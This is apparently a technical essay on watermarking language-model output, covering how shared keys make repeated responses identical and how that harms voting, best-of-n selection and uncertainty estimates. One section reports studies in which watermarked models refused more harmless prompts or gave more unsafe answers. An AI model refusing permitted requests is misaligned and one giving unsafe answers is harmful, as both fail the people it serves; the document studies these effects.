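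The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model. It feeds in the prompt and the response together, regenerates the noise from the seed, and works out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match exactly. Most mismatches occur because adding numbers in a different order slightly changes the rounding, which can change the winner when two tokens are almost tied. The verifier therefore scores each mismatch by how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one. With 300 tokens, it could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits each.

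Responses with different seeds are independent even if they share long phrases, because the text does not affect the noise. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set the seed. An overseer could then choose ten different seeds and confirm by replay that the provider had used them.

Replay requires the prompt, the seed, the sampling procedure and the model's weights, so only the provider can do it for a model with secret weights, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher or journalist who finds a suspicious paragraph has only the text, which contains no evidence of its origin without the log. The provider could score the paragraph against every logged seed, because the Gumbel-max score needs neither the prompt nor the model. But this amounts to using a key pool with one key for every response the provider has ever produced. With a million responses in the log, detection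 would need nearly six times as much text as it would for a watermark with a single key.

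## The view that responses must be exactly independent: recording used contexts

Every extra key raises the score a marked text must reach. A provider can instead keep one key and never let the sampler use the same keyed numbers twice. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, do this with a context history, a list of the keyed contexts already used. If the current context is on the list, the sampler draws the token with true random numbers and leaves it unmarked.

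SynthID-Text and vLLM do the same but clear the list after each response. This is SynthID-Text's default, according to ETH SRI's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. If the sampler instead clears the list only after all ten responses to a request are finished, no response can reuse another's numbers.

Hu and colleagues reached this view by considering text quality. They argue that if a watermark made text worse, a user could in principle detect it by measuring quality, so a watermark that no user can detect does not reduce quality. In their simplest example, a service should return a random bit but returns a bit of the secret key instead. A user who asks once cannot detect the substitution, because the key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A user who asks several times can detect it, because the service returns the same bit every time. To rule this out, they require "n-shot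 undetectability", which means that n responses to a prompt are jointly distortion-free.

### Why a shared history makes responses independent

The proof treats the keyed numbers as a table with one row of random numbers for each possible context. It makes no difference whether the whole table is filled in beforehand or each row is drawn when the sampler first reads it, so we can assume that each row stays blank until then.

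1. The sampler reads each row at most once per request, because the context goes on the list the first time. Every row it reads is therefore newly rolled and unrelated to anything that any of the responses contains so far.
2. Given new random numbers, the Gumbel-max rule picks token v with probability p_v.
3. Where the context is already on the list, true random numbers also pick v with probability p_v.
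4. At every position, marked or not, the next token therefore has exactly the probability that the model gives it after the earlier text of its own response. The contents of the other responses make no difference. Multiplying these probabilities over all positions in all responses gives P(x₁) × ... × P(x_K), which is the condition for being jointly distortion-free.

In the weather example, suppose ten responses reach the same context. The first uses the key to choose its next word, and the other nine sample theirs at random without the key. Averaged over keys, each of the ten has "grey" as its next word 20% of the time, and no two of them are linked.

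The responses do affect each other in one way, since a context used to mark one response can't be used to mark another. But this changes only the source of the random numbers, not the probabilities. Guo and colleagues add a condition: when responses share a context, the sampler must decide which one gets it without looking at the random numbers in that context's row. If it chose the response that would score highest with those numbers, step 2 would fail. Going through the responses in a fixed order prevents this.

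The argument works for any way of building contexts and any sampler that gives each token the right probability on average. One of the two samplers that Hu and colleagues tried is the β-watermark with β = 0.

The proof assumes that the keyed numbers behave like truly random ones. Christ and colleagues' guarantee holds only against users with limited computing power. Hu and colleagues write that their own method has no such restriction, though it must store the list of used contexts. That is true with an ideal table of random numbers, but in practice they compute the numbers with SHA-256, a standard hash function, so a working system also relies on users having limited computing power. The generator in vLLM gives less assurance because its designers built it for statistical quality, not to resist attack.

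### How shared phrases dilute the mark

Ten solutions to one problem repeat the names and quantities in the question, along with many stock phrases. Only the first response to reach a phrase carries the mark there. Guo and colleagues call this loss dilution and measure it by ω, the share of scored positions that carry the mark. When they had Qwen2.5-7B write ten JSON solutions to each GSM8K problem, ω was 53% with four-token contexts and 36% with two-token contexts, which repeat more often.

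The detector has only one text, so it can't identify which positions the sampler left unmarked. It scores every position, and the unmarked ones add chance variation but no signal. If every marked position carried an equal signal, the length needed for detection would grow in proportion to 1/ω², where ω is the fraction of positions marked. With 53% marked, the detector would need about 3.6 times as much text as for a fully marked response, while testing ten keys requires only 1.8 times as much.

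The real loss is probably smaller, because contested positions are likely to occur mostly in stock phrases, where the next word is almost certain and the mark would have been weak anyway. Guo and colleagues offer this explanation but did not measure it directly.

Longer contexts coincide less often. In the same test, ω rose to 65% with six tokens and 73% with eight. But longer contexts also make the watermark easier to destroy by editing.

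### How SOLO builds its contexts

SOLO, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, keeps the history for one request and changes what goes into a context. Each context consists of:

- the last two tokens;
- one token from the ten before those, called an anchor;
- a second anchor from the twenty tokens before that.

The sampler computes a hash for each token in the stretch and picks the token with the smallest hash as the anchor. The hash is a scrambled number that depends only on which token it is. At the start of a response, when a stretch is still empty, the sampler uses a placeholder as the anchor.

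The sampler writes all the responses in parallel, one token at a time, going through them in a fixed order at each step. For each unfinished response, it gets the model's probabilities and builds the context. If the context is new to the request, the sampler puts it on the list and applies the Gumbel-max rule with the provider's single key. Otherwise, it draws the token with true random numbers. The detector rebuilds the contexts from one response, without the prompt or the other responses, and adds up the usual score for that key.

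Suppose a request produces these two responses, and each word, number and comma is one token:

- Six times four, so the answer is 24
- Four boxes of six eggs, so the answer is 24

Both responses begin with an empty context. The first response in the order uses it, so "Six" comes from the key and "Four" comes from true randomness. After that, their contexts differ until they reach the shared phrase. The table shows the contexts for the last two words, assuming "times" has the smallest hash in the first response and "boxes" in the second. The farther stretch is still empty in texts this short, so each context has only one real anchor.

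| Word to choose | Last four tokens, both responses | SOLO context, first response | SOLO context, second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | comma, so, the, answer | the, answer + times | the, answer + boxes |
| 24 | so, the, answer, is | answer, is + times | answer, is + boxes |

With four-token contexts, the shorter response reaches both contexts first, so the longer one is unmarked at "is" and "24". With SOLO, both responses are marked at both words. The draws for "24" are independent in either case.

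Two stretches can have the same anchor. If "so" had the smallest hash in both, the contexts would match and only the first response would carry the mark. For a randomly chosen hash, the chance of this is the number of distinct tokens the stretches share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in both combined. Just before "24", the stretches share three of eleven distinct tokens (the comma, "so" and "the"), so the chance that their anchors match is 3/11, or 27%.

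In the GSM8K test with JSON answers, SOLO raised ω from 53% to 68%. Guo and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model, task and answer format, and in all of them SOLO's ω was 7 to 17 points higher than that of four-token contexts.

Measurements of agreement broadly fit the proof. On TriviaQA, averaged over five models, agreement inflation was −0.1% with four-token contexts and a history, and 0.3% with SOLO, compared with 85% for a shared key and no history. Individual results vary more. With Ministral-3-8B on GSM8K in JSON, SOLO's inflation was −8.5%, with a reported margin from −14.8% to −3.0%, which excludes the zero the proof predicts. But those margins were calculated with the experiment's three keys held fixed. The proof concerns the average over all keys, and three keys are too few for their differences to cancel out.

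### One diluted key against ten undiluted ones

Guo and colleagues derive a condition under which a detector finds more responses with a single key and a history than with ten separate keys. Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average. Let n be the number of tokens the detector scores, and let μ be the average amount by which a marked token's score exceeds 1. For the weather words, μ is 0.78.

Since only a share ω of the tokens carries the mark, the total score exceeds its unmarked average by ωμn. The total for unmarked text has a standard deviation of √n, so a typical marked response lies ωμ√n standard deviations above the unmarked average. At a false positive rate of 1%, it needs to reach 2.33. With ten keys, every token carries the mark and a typical response lies μ√n standard deviations above the average, but it needs to reach 3.09. The history therefore does better when dilution costs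 less than the difference between the two thresholds:

(1 − ω)μ√n < 0.76.

This holds for μ√n below about 1.6 when ω is 53%, and below about 2.4 when ω is 68%. The next table applies these limits to responses with different amounts of signal, assuming that the scores of marked responses have a standard deviation of 1.

| μ√n | Detected with one key, ω = 68% | Detected with ten keys |
|---|---|---|
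| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2.4 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 65% | 82% |
| 7.8 | over 99% | over 99% |

The last row is for 100 tokens that are all as open as the weather example. By this calculation, SOLO would do better only on responses that both methods usually miss.

In practice, SOLO did better than the formula predicts, detecting significantly more unedited responses than ten keys in 21 of the 26 combinations, including some where both methods detected most responses. The formula assumes that every position carries the same signal. If contested positions carry less than average, a response with 68% of its positions marked keeps more than 68% of its signal. When Guo and colleagues compared designs on GSM8K with JSON answers, those with a history overtook ten keys once ω passed 60–65%.

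With fewer responses, fewer contexts repeat. When Guo and colleagues asked for four responses instead of ten, SOLO's ω rose from 68% to 82%. They still compared SOLO with a pool of ten keys, although four responses need only four. Against four keys, the threshold difference is 0.48 instead of 0.76, and the condition holds for μ√n below about 2.7. By the formula, SOLO therefore fares only slightly better with four responses than with ten.

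### Why one edit damages only a few positions

If someone replaces one word in the middle of a response, the detector can no longer match the keyed numbers at that position or at the next two, whose contexts include the word.

The word also lies in the ten-token stretches used for ten later positions. At each of these positions, the anchor changes only if the old word had the smallest hash in the stretch or the new word now has it. Each has a one in ten chance, so on average 10 × 2/10 = 2 positions get a different anchor. For the twenty-token stretches, the average is also 2 (20 × 2/20). One replaced word therefore spoils at most seven positions on average, however long the response is. The limit is eight for an inserted word and seven for a deleted one.

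These limits assume that the words within each stretch are all different and that the edit comes at least 32 tokens after the start. Guo and colleagues also made one random edit to each of 600 real responses from Qwen2.5-7B. SOLO lost an average of 5.0 to 6.9 positions, depending on the kind of edit and the answer format, while four-token contexts lost an average of 3.9 to 5.0.

Taking anchors from fixed distances would be simpler, and it raised ω to 89%. But inserting a word pushes all the earlier text one place further back, which changes the anchor at nearly every position within reach. One insertion spoiled 28 to 30 positions on average.

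The calculation for SOLO also fails if the editor knows the hash, because they could insert a word with a very small hash. That word would become the anchor in every stretch that contains it and spoil up to 33 positions. Inserting such a word every few dozen tokens could remove most of the mark. Guo and colleagues used a public hash in their experiments but recommend that a working system compute it from the provider's secret key. The proof of independence still holds with this change, and the limits apply again to editors who don't have the key.

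### What each part of SOLO contributes

Guo and colleagues changed the parts one at a time to find out which matter, again with Qwen2.5-7B and JSON answers to GSM8K. The table compares different contexts, all with a history for each request, and includes ten separate keys for reference. For the last column, they deleted each token with probability 5% and inserted random tokens at the same rate.

| Context | Positions marked | Detected, unedited | Detected after edits |
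|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 tokens, no anchors | 36% | 18.4% | 11.5% |
| Last 4 tokens | 53% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Last 6 tokens | 65% | 36.1% | 14.3% |
| Last 8 tokens | 73% | 39.9% | 11.7% |
| SOLO | 68% | 37.1% | 17.6% |
| Ten keys, no history | 100% | 33.1% | 13.6% |

Removing both anchors halves SOLO's detection rate on unedited text. Replacing them with a single anchor from roughly the last thirty tokens gives a rate of 26.2%, which is worse than plain four-token contexts. Making the two stretches 40% shorter or 50% longer changed the rate by at most 3 points.

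Eight-token contexts are simpler than SOLO and slightly better on unedited text, but the anchors add resistance to editing. A provider who cared only about text copied word for word could use a history with long contexts and no anchors.

Guo and colleagues had used the same model and problems to confirm their choice of two anchors over one, so these figures may slightly overstate the design's performance. They then kept the design unchanged and repeated the comparison on two other models. Removing the anchors cut detection from 32.8% to 14.0% with Qwen2.5-14B and from 48.0% to 29.5% with Ministral-3-8B. Eight-token contexts again did slightly better on unedited text, and SOLO did 5 to 7 points better after insertions and deletions.

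Removing the history while keeping the anchors raised detection to 55.7%, because every position then carried the mark. But the responses became coupled again, and 15% of requests returned ten identical responses, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary shared key with four-token contexts. SOLO's longer contexts probably recur less often within a response, which leaves fewer truly random draws to make the responses diverge.

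### Separate requests

SOLO clears its list after each request, so the guarantee covers only responses requested together. If a program makes ten separate calls for one response each, every call starts with an empty list. When all the calls use the same key, this is the same as SOLO without its history, and ten short answers will usually be identical.

Repeating a request does less harm when each request asks for several responses. Suppose a user sends the same question ten times and asks for ten one-word answers each time. In every request, the same keyed numbers determine the first answer, and the other nine are drawn independently. The hundred answers consist of ten copies of one draw and ninety independent draws, so together they are equivalent to about 53 independent answers. With a fixed pool of ten keys, they would be equivalent to at most ten.

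A stored history can also reveal the watermark to users who only send queries, according to earlier work that Guo and colleagues cite.

The server could keep its list for longer. Hu and colleagues prove that any number of responses are independent if the list is never cleared. But every server would have to check the same list before each token, and with millions of users, a provider would soon have most common contexts on the list. Later texts would carry the watermark only where their wording was unusual.

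*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) states that a detectable watermark that is distortion-free for each response can't preserve the model's distribution when a user repeats the same prompt. A permanent list of used contexts avoids this distortion only by gradually giving up detection. Each time the prompt is repeated, more of its likely contexts are already on the list, until new responses carry almost no watermark. A list that lasted for one customer's batch of calls would be a compromise, with the watermark weakening over the batch. Guo and colleagues name the extension to separate requests as future work.

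Guo and colleagues tested five open models with at most 14 billion parameters, using questions from three benchmarks and requesting no more than ten responses at temperature 1. People who pick the best of several candidates sometimes generate a hundred or more. The proof of independence also covers requests of that size, but dilution would be worse by an unknown amount. They also did not test programming tasks, where people use software tests to choose among the candidates and many solutions share long runs of standard code.

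## What coupling does to majority voting and best-of-n selection

Every remedy for coupling has a drawback, so a provider needs to know how much harm coupling does if left unfixed. People who sample repeatedly to get better answers either take a majority vote or pick the best candidate. Coupling harms both methods, but how much varies widely by task.

### When a vote improves an answer

With enough independent responses, a majority vote returns the model's most probable answer. Voting therefore improves accuracy when that answer is right but the model doesn't always give it, and reduces accuracy when that answer is wrong.

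In the earlier example, a vote among eleven independent responses raised accuracy from 60% to 75%. On two-answer questions that the model gets right only 30% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 8%. Full coupling undoes both changes, so it improves the vote's accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. But on a test with four easier questions for every harder one, a single response scores 54% and an independent vote scores 62%, so full coupling lowers the vote's score by eight points.

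### Measured losses in voting and coverage

The main measurements come from Guo and colleagues, who drew ten responses per question from five open models in the Qwen2.5, Ministral 3 and Olmo 3 families. Without a watermark, a vote among ten responses was on average 5.5 points more accurate on TriviaQA than a single response. With a single fixed key, the vote was 6.1 points less accurate than without a watermark, so the key removed the whole benefit of voting. Full coupling should remove only the 5.5-point gain, and the other 0.6 points may be chance, since each figure averages only three keys.

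The table shows the average loss across the five models under a fixed key, in percentage points, along with the smallest and largest loss for any one model. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of the ten responses is right.

| Task and format | Loss in majority accuracy | Range | Loss in coverage | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 5.2 | 2.4–7.0 | 14.4 | 8.6–21.6 |
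| TriviaQA, JSON | 6.9 | 2.4–10.9 | 17.3 | 11.9–21.9 |
| GSM8K | 2.5 | 1.8–3.0 | 3.0 | 1.6–4.2 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 2.1 | 1.2–4.0 | 3.1 | 1.8–4.7 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 3.6 | 0.7–6.3 | 4.3 | 2.7–6.9 |

These models rarely fail at GSM8K, so even a small loss in accuracy is a large relative increase in errors. When Qwen2.5-7B answered in JSON with vLLM's default watermark, the share of wrong majority answers rose from 7.2% to 11.7%, an increase that someone using voting to remove the last few errors would notice.

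Coverage falls further than majority accuracy because a correct answer contributes to coverage even when it loses the vote. A correct answer with a probability of only 10% will hardly ever win a majority vote, but at least one of ten independent responses will contain it 65% of the time.

The format matters as much for coverage as for agreement. With Olmo 3, a truly random opening cut the coverage loss on TriviaQA from 21.6 to 6.4 points when the model reasoned first. With JSON answers, it cut the loss only from 21.9 to 21.7 points.

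The comparison with exactly independent responses is the best evidence that coupling causes most of this damage. On TriviaQA, separate keys for each response lowered majority accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and a shared context history lowered it by 0.2 to 0.3. SOLO changed coverage by at most 1.1 points on any task. These methods also mark the text with keyed numbers, so the losses under a fixed key can't come from the watermark itself.

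The SynthID-Text results are harder to interpret. The watermark lowered majority accuracy on TriviaQA by 3.7 points on average and coverage by up to 11.9 points, which fits its weaker coupling. But on GSM8K with the larger Ministral model, majority accuracy fell by 4.4 points even though the answers agreed less often than without a watermark, which coupling within a request can't explain. The three keys may happen to make bad wording more likely in phrases that many solutions share, or the research implementation may have lowered the quality of single responses.

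### The best of n candidates

Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of best-of-n selection, because even a perfect judge can't pick a right answer that isn't among the candidates. Most judges give graded scores, so it helps to calculate how much extra candidates help in a simple case.

Suppose the reward for a candidate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n independent candidates scores below x only if all n do, which happens with probability x^n. The expected best reward is therefore the integral of 1 − x^n from 0 to 1:

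1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

If the n candidates are identical, they all have the same reward, so the best of them averages one half for any n. The last column below gives the corresponding gain, in standard deviations above the average, when rewards follow a normal distribution.

| Candidates | Best reward, independent | Best reward, identical | Gain for normal rewards, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
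| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.54 |

The first few candidates bring most of the gain, so a little coupling does little harm to best-of-n selection. If ten responses pick their keys at random from a pool of 16, and responses with the same key are identical, there are between seven and eight different candidates on average. The expected best reward is about 0.88, compared with 0.91 for ten independent responses. With a pool of two keys, it falls to 0.67.

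Coverage matters most in programming, because tests can pick out the one working program among many failures. If a shared key caused the missing import lines in TextSeal's programs, it could remove the line from all ten candidates, leaving no working program for the tests to find.

### Watermarks, refusals and truthfulness

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) propose in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* that best-of-n selection can also repair a watermark's side effects. They first measured how red-green list and Gumbel-max watermarks change the behaviour that developers train into a model, such as refusing harmful requests.

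The experiments initially used four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 1, and later added three with 14 to 27 billion. The safety tests used 3,819 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. The tests for excessive caution used 680 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded truthfulness from 0 to 5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

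Truthfulness fell for all four smaller models, and the red-green list lowered it more than Gumbel-max did. Among the larger models, truthfulness also fell considerably for Mistral-Small, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their unwatermarked scores.

Watermarking raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others. Verma and colleagues report that Phi-3-Mini became more cautious, with refusals of harmless prompts rising by 14.2% with the red-green list and 43.5% with Gumbel-max, but they don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. They call this effect "guard amplification" and a loss of safety "guard attenuation". Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more unsafe answers, up 1.2% with the red-green list and 3.9% with Gumbel-max. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B also became less safe, while their refusals of harmless prompts barely changed. In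 some models, the red-green list added as many as 200 unsafe answers about economic harm.

Their explanation is that the key sorts words without regard to meaning, so a red-green watermark may happen to put the words of a refusal on the red list and those of a harmful answer on the green list. This explanation makes sense for a method that changes probabilities, but not for Gumbel-max. Any change in Gumbel-max's refusal rate should disappear when averaged over keys, as should the loss of accuracy that Ye and colleagues reported.

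A single shared key could explain it, and could even explain why models moved in opposite directions. Suppose a response can open with either a refusal or an answer, and the model gives the refusal probability p. Let a be −ln r for the refusal and b be −ln r for the answer. The Gumbel-max rule picks the refusal when a/p is smaller than b/(1 − p), which simplifies to

p > a/(a + b).

If the sampler fills the first word's context with a placeholder, or takes it from a fixed marker at the end of the user's message, then the context, a and b are the same for every prompt. The key therefore sets one cut-off for the whole benchmark, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The model refuses every prompt whose refusal probability is above the cut-off and answers the rest. A low cut-off looks like guard amplification, and a high one looks like guard attenuation. Models with different vocabularies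 would get different cut-offs from the same key.

This remains a conjecture, because real refusals have more than two openings and Verma and colleagues do not report results for separate keys. Even if the shifts cancelled out over many keys, a provider that used one key would still have whatever cut-off that key produced.

### Repairing the damage by selection

The repair, Alignment Resampling, generates a few watermarked responses and returns the one that scores highest with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences between answers. With four candidates, all the models matched or beat their unwatermarked truthfulness scores, and two candidates were often enough. Unsafe answers and needless refusals both fell in most cases. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini with the red-green list refused slightly more harmless prompts.

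Selecting the most fluent candidate does little to raise reward scores, because a harmful answer can also be fluent. When Verma and colleagues kept the response with the lowest perplexity, reward scores did not improve with the red-green list on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they improved only slightly with Gumbel-max.

Their theory assumes independent candidates whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the watermark lowers the average reward by ε, the best of n marked candidates beats one unmarked response by at least

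σ√(ln n/(π ln 2)) − ε

on average. For two candidates, the first term is 0.56σ, the exact value in the table above. Two candidates therefore make up for any watermark that costs less than 0.56 standard deviations of reward. For four, the formula gives 0.80σ, which is a valid lower limit but well short of the exact 1.03σ. Verma and colleagues describe the formula as tight for large n. In fact the gain from independent normal rewards approaches σ√(2 ln n), about twice as much.

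Their measured gains still stayed close to the lower formula at temperatures of 0.8 to 1, so extra candidates helped less than the ideal case predicts. Coupling is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same thing happened with the red-green list, whose draws remain truly random. The reason may be that the rewards don't follow a normal distribution.

The more serious objection is that the comparison gives the watermarked model two or four attempts and the unwatermarked model only one, though selection would help the unwatermarked model too. Under the theory's assumptions, the watermark still causes a loss of ε at every n, and the repair makes up for it only by using more computation. Generating two candidates takes roughly twice the computation of generating one, although a server can produce them in parallel. Users who already choose the best of several responses would need to generate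 even more to make up the loss.

Selecting by reward weakens detection only slightly, since every candidate is watermarked and the reward model has no access to the key. In tests on 1,024 prompts, choosing between two candidates raised the share of watermarked texts that the detector missed from 2.5% to 3.3% for Llama with Gumbel-max, and from 6.1% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-14B with the red-green list. The detectors had false positive rates of 4% to 10%, so the tests are weak evidence about detection at the usual rate of 1%.

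### Why the Gumbel watermark had to change

Alignment Resampling can't work with ordinary Gumbel-max, because Gumbel-max makes all the candidates for a prompt identical. Verma and colleagues therefore switched to what is in effect the GumbelSoft rule with τ set to 1.

This setting distorts single responses more than τ = 0.5 does. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability of the likelier token is now

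∫ 9u/(1 + 8u) du = 0.816,

with u running from 0 to 1. The less likely token's chance rises from 10% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% at τ = 0.5. Verma and colleagues describe this as a mild smoothing that keeps the order of the tokens, and they judge that the benefits of selection outweigh it. But the judge must then undo errors that the sampler introduced to give the judge a choice.

The change also doesn't make the candidates independent. When two tokens are equally likely, two candidates that share the keyed numbers get the same token two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for independent draws. Giving each of four candidates its own key would avoid both problems, but detection would need about 1.5 times as much text.

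### When selection is the watermark

In Alignment Resampling, every candidate carries the mark and the choice among them depends only on quality. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) instead uses the choice to create the mark. The model writes n drafts without keyed sampling. The program then scores each draft with the secret key and returns the one with the lowest p-value, the probability that an unrelated text would score at least as high.

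The p-value of an ordinary draft is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the detector flags texts with p-values below α, it recognises the returned text with probability

1 − (1 − α)^n.

The same formula makes a large key pool prone to false positives, but here it helps detection. Detection doesn't depend on the length of the text, so even a short text can carry a watermark as long as the drafts differ. However, generating the drafts takes computing time. At a false positive rate of 1%, ten drafts give a detection rate of only 10%, and it takes 69 drafts to reach 50%.

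Selecting one passage at a time requires generating far less text. Giboulot and Furon calculate that a text of 512 tokens, written in nine passages with 15 drafts of each, gives a detection rate of 96% at a false positive rate of one in a million. This requires generating the equivalent of 15 full texts, while choosing among complete texts would require more than 3 million. The 96% assumes the detector is given the start of each passage. A detector that only adds up the scores of all tokens is slightly weaker on unedited text but much more robust to edits.

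The calculation requires independent drafts. If all n are identical, they have the same p-value and selection achieves nothing. Even without a shared key, drafts often begin alike. For example, most answers to "Who are you?" start with "I am". Giboulot and Furon therefore use a deterministic search to give the drafts of each passage different first words. This makes the drafts more independent, but it can lower quality by producing unlikely openings. In their tests on three models, detection rates were close to 100% at a false-positive rate of one in a million, with a negligible rise in perplexity.

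### Keeping the model's probabilities

Bahri and Wieting (2024) point out in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* that WaterMax is not distortion-free. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 90% and "no" with probability 10%, and the program selects from ten drafts without forcing them to differ. Both answers appear among the drafts 65% of the time. When they do, each is equally likely to have the better keyed score, no matter how many copies of it there are. Averaged over keys, the program therefore returns "no" 33% of the time, rather than 10%.

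Bahri and Wieting correct for the number of copies. Suppose a text appears c times among m drafts and has a keyed score u, scaled so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. Their program returns the text with the largest

u^(m/c).

This is the Gumbel-max rule, with the text's share of the drafts in place of the model's probability. If nine of ten drafts are "yes" and one is "no", the rule returns "no" for one key in ten. Since a text's share of the drafts equals its probability on average, the rule returns each text with its original probability. The proof assumes that the keyed scores of different drafts are independent. When several drafts share a run of tokens, the program counts the run for only one of them, chosen at random, to make this assumption more plausible.

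The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, so customers can use it to mark text from a model that somebody else runs. For drafts of a single token, Bahri and Wieting prove a lower limit on the detector's AUROC for a text of T tokens:

1/(1 + 1/(3Tλ²α²)), where λ = (m/(m + 1) − 1/2)/ln m.

Here α is the average entropy of the sampled drafts, calculated with natural logarithms. The term m/(m + 1) is the expected highest of m uniform scores, as in the reward example. With ten drafts per token and choices as open as the three weather words, α is about 0.92, and 100 tokens are enough to guarantee an AUROC of at least 89%.

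Preserving the model's probabilities in each response doesn't make repeated responses independent. As the number of drafts, m, grows, a text's share of the drafts approaches its true probability, and the program becomes an ordinary Gumbel-max sampler that returns the same short answer every time. More drafts therefore strengthen the watermark but also make repeated responses more alike. Bahri and Wieting suggest picking keys at random from a set to reduce distortion, but acknowledge that this weakens detection.

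In a chain of services, each company can add its own watermark to the output of the one before. Coupling limits this. If the first provider uses a fixed-key Gumbel-max sampler, a customer who asks for ten drafts of a short text gets the same draft ten times and cannot add a second watermark by choosing among them.

### One choice for two purposes

A program that creates the mark by selection can't spend the same choice on quality. Suppose the reward and the keyed score of a candidate are unrelated and both follow normal distributions. If the program picks the candidate with the largest weighted sum of the two, the average gains in quality and in keyed score satisfy

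(gain in quality)² + (gain in keyed score)² = c²,

where both gains are in standard deviations and c is the best-of-n gain from the earlier table. With ten candidates, c is 1.54. Putting all the weight on the key leaves quality at its average, and putting all the weight on quality leaves no mark. Equal weights give 1.09 for each, about what four candidates would give for either purpose alone.

A gain of 1.09 standard deviations is also far below the 2.33 that detection requires at a false positive rate of 1%. Selecting passage by passage adds up the keyed gains, but a judge would have to rate unfinished answers, and a passage that reads well may lead to a wrong conclusion. A keyed sampler that gives each candidate independent numbers avoids this competition because every candidate carries a mark, so the judge can choose on quality alone.

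## What coupling does to uncertainty estimates and lie detection

Voting and best-of-n selection use repeated responses to get a better answer. Overseers also use repeated responses to decide whether to trust an answer. They might ask a question ten times, and if the answers differ widely, they treat the model as uncertain and look the answer up or pass the question to a person. A shared watermark key can hide this variation and make an uncertain model look certain.

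### Counting meanings instead of words

The vote share works well for short answers but badly for full sentences, because "It opened in 1887" and "The opening year was 1887" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before counting them. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

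1. Sample several responses to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten at temperature 1, "varying only the random seed".
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model judges this with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups,

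H = −(the sum over groups of p_c ln p_c),

where p_c is the share of responses in group c.

Suppose someone asks when a small railway bridge opened, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to 1887, 30% to 1889 and 20% to 1892. The table shows a typical set of ten independent answers and a set produced with one shared key.

| | Independent | Shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Answers meaning 1887 | 5 | 0 |
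| Answers meaning 1889 | 3 | 10 |
| Answers meaning 1892 | 2 | 0 |
| Vote share of the top answer | 50% | 100% |
| Semantic entropy | 1.03 | 0 |

The maximum entropy for three groups is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the entropy of the independent answers is close to the maximum. With the shared key, the entropy is zero, the same as when the model puts all its probability on one meaning.

Ten independent answers won't always split five, three and two. Their entropy averages about 0.92, slightly below the model's true 1.03, because a small sample can miss a rare answer. Drawing more independent samples corrects this bias, but the entropy stays at zero if the samples all use the same keyed numbers.

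Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that uses the model's probabilities for the responses instead of counting them. This doesn't solve the problem, because their formula rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to 1. If there is only one group, its rescaled probability is 1 and the entropy is zero, even if the model gave that answer a probability of 30%.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. With a fixed key, the answer is just as arbitrary, since another key could have produced a different one, but the overseer can no longer detect this by asking again.

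### Why the usual error is false confidence

Ordinary sampling noise makes a model look too sure on some questions and too doubtful on others. Coupling is more one-sided, because sharing keyed numbers can only raise the chance that two responses agree. In the agreement formula, that chance is S + ρκ(1 − S), which is never below S.

Coupling matters because overseers act on agreement between responses. Suppose a program receives 100 questions, accepts an answer if at least eight of ten responses give it, and sends all other questions to a person. On 60 of the questions, the model has a 95% chance of giving the right answer. On the other 40, it has a 50% chance of giving the right answer, a 30% chance of giving one wrong answer, and a 20% chance of giving another. With independent responses, the program accepts about 62 answers, nearly all of them right. With ten identical responses, it accepts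 all 100 answers, of which 77 are right on average, and sends no questions to a person, including the 40 that the rule was meant to catch.

In the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, vLLM's default watermark lowered the vote share's AUROC from 83% to 50%, or chance, for short TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC counts a tie as half, and almost every comparison was a tie because the model gave ten identical responses to nearly every question. A truly random opening restored the AUROC to 83% for short answers, but for JSON answers it reached only 52%, compared with 85% without a watermark.

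Grouping answers by meaning doesn't protect against this. The next table gives the AUROC (in percent) of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, computed from the answers in ten responses.

| Model | Reasoning first, no watermark | One key | SynthID-Text | JSON, no watermark | One key | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.7 | 52.9 | 74.2 | 84.6 | 53.1 | 73.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 77.4 | 86.6 | 53.3 | 78.6 |
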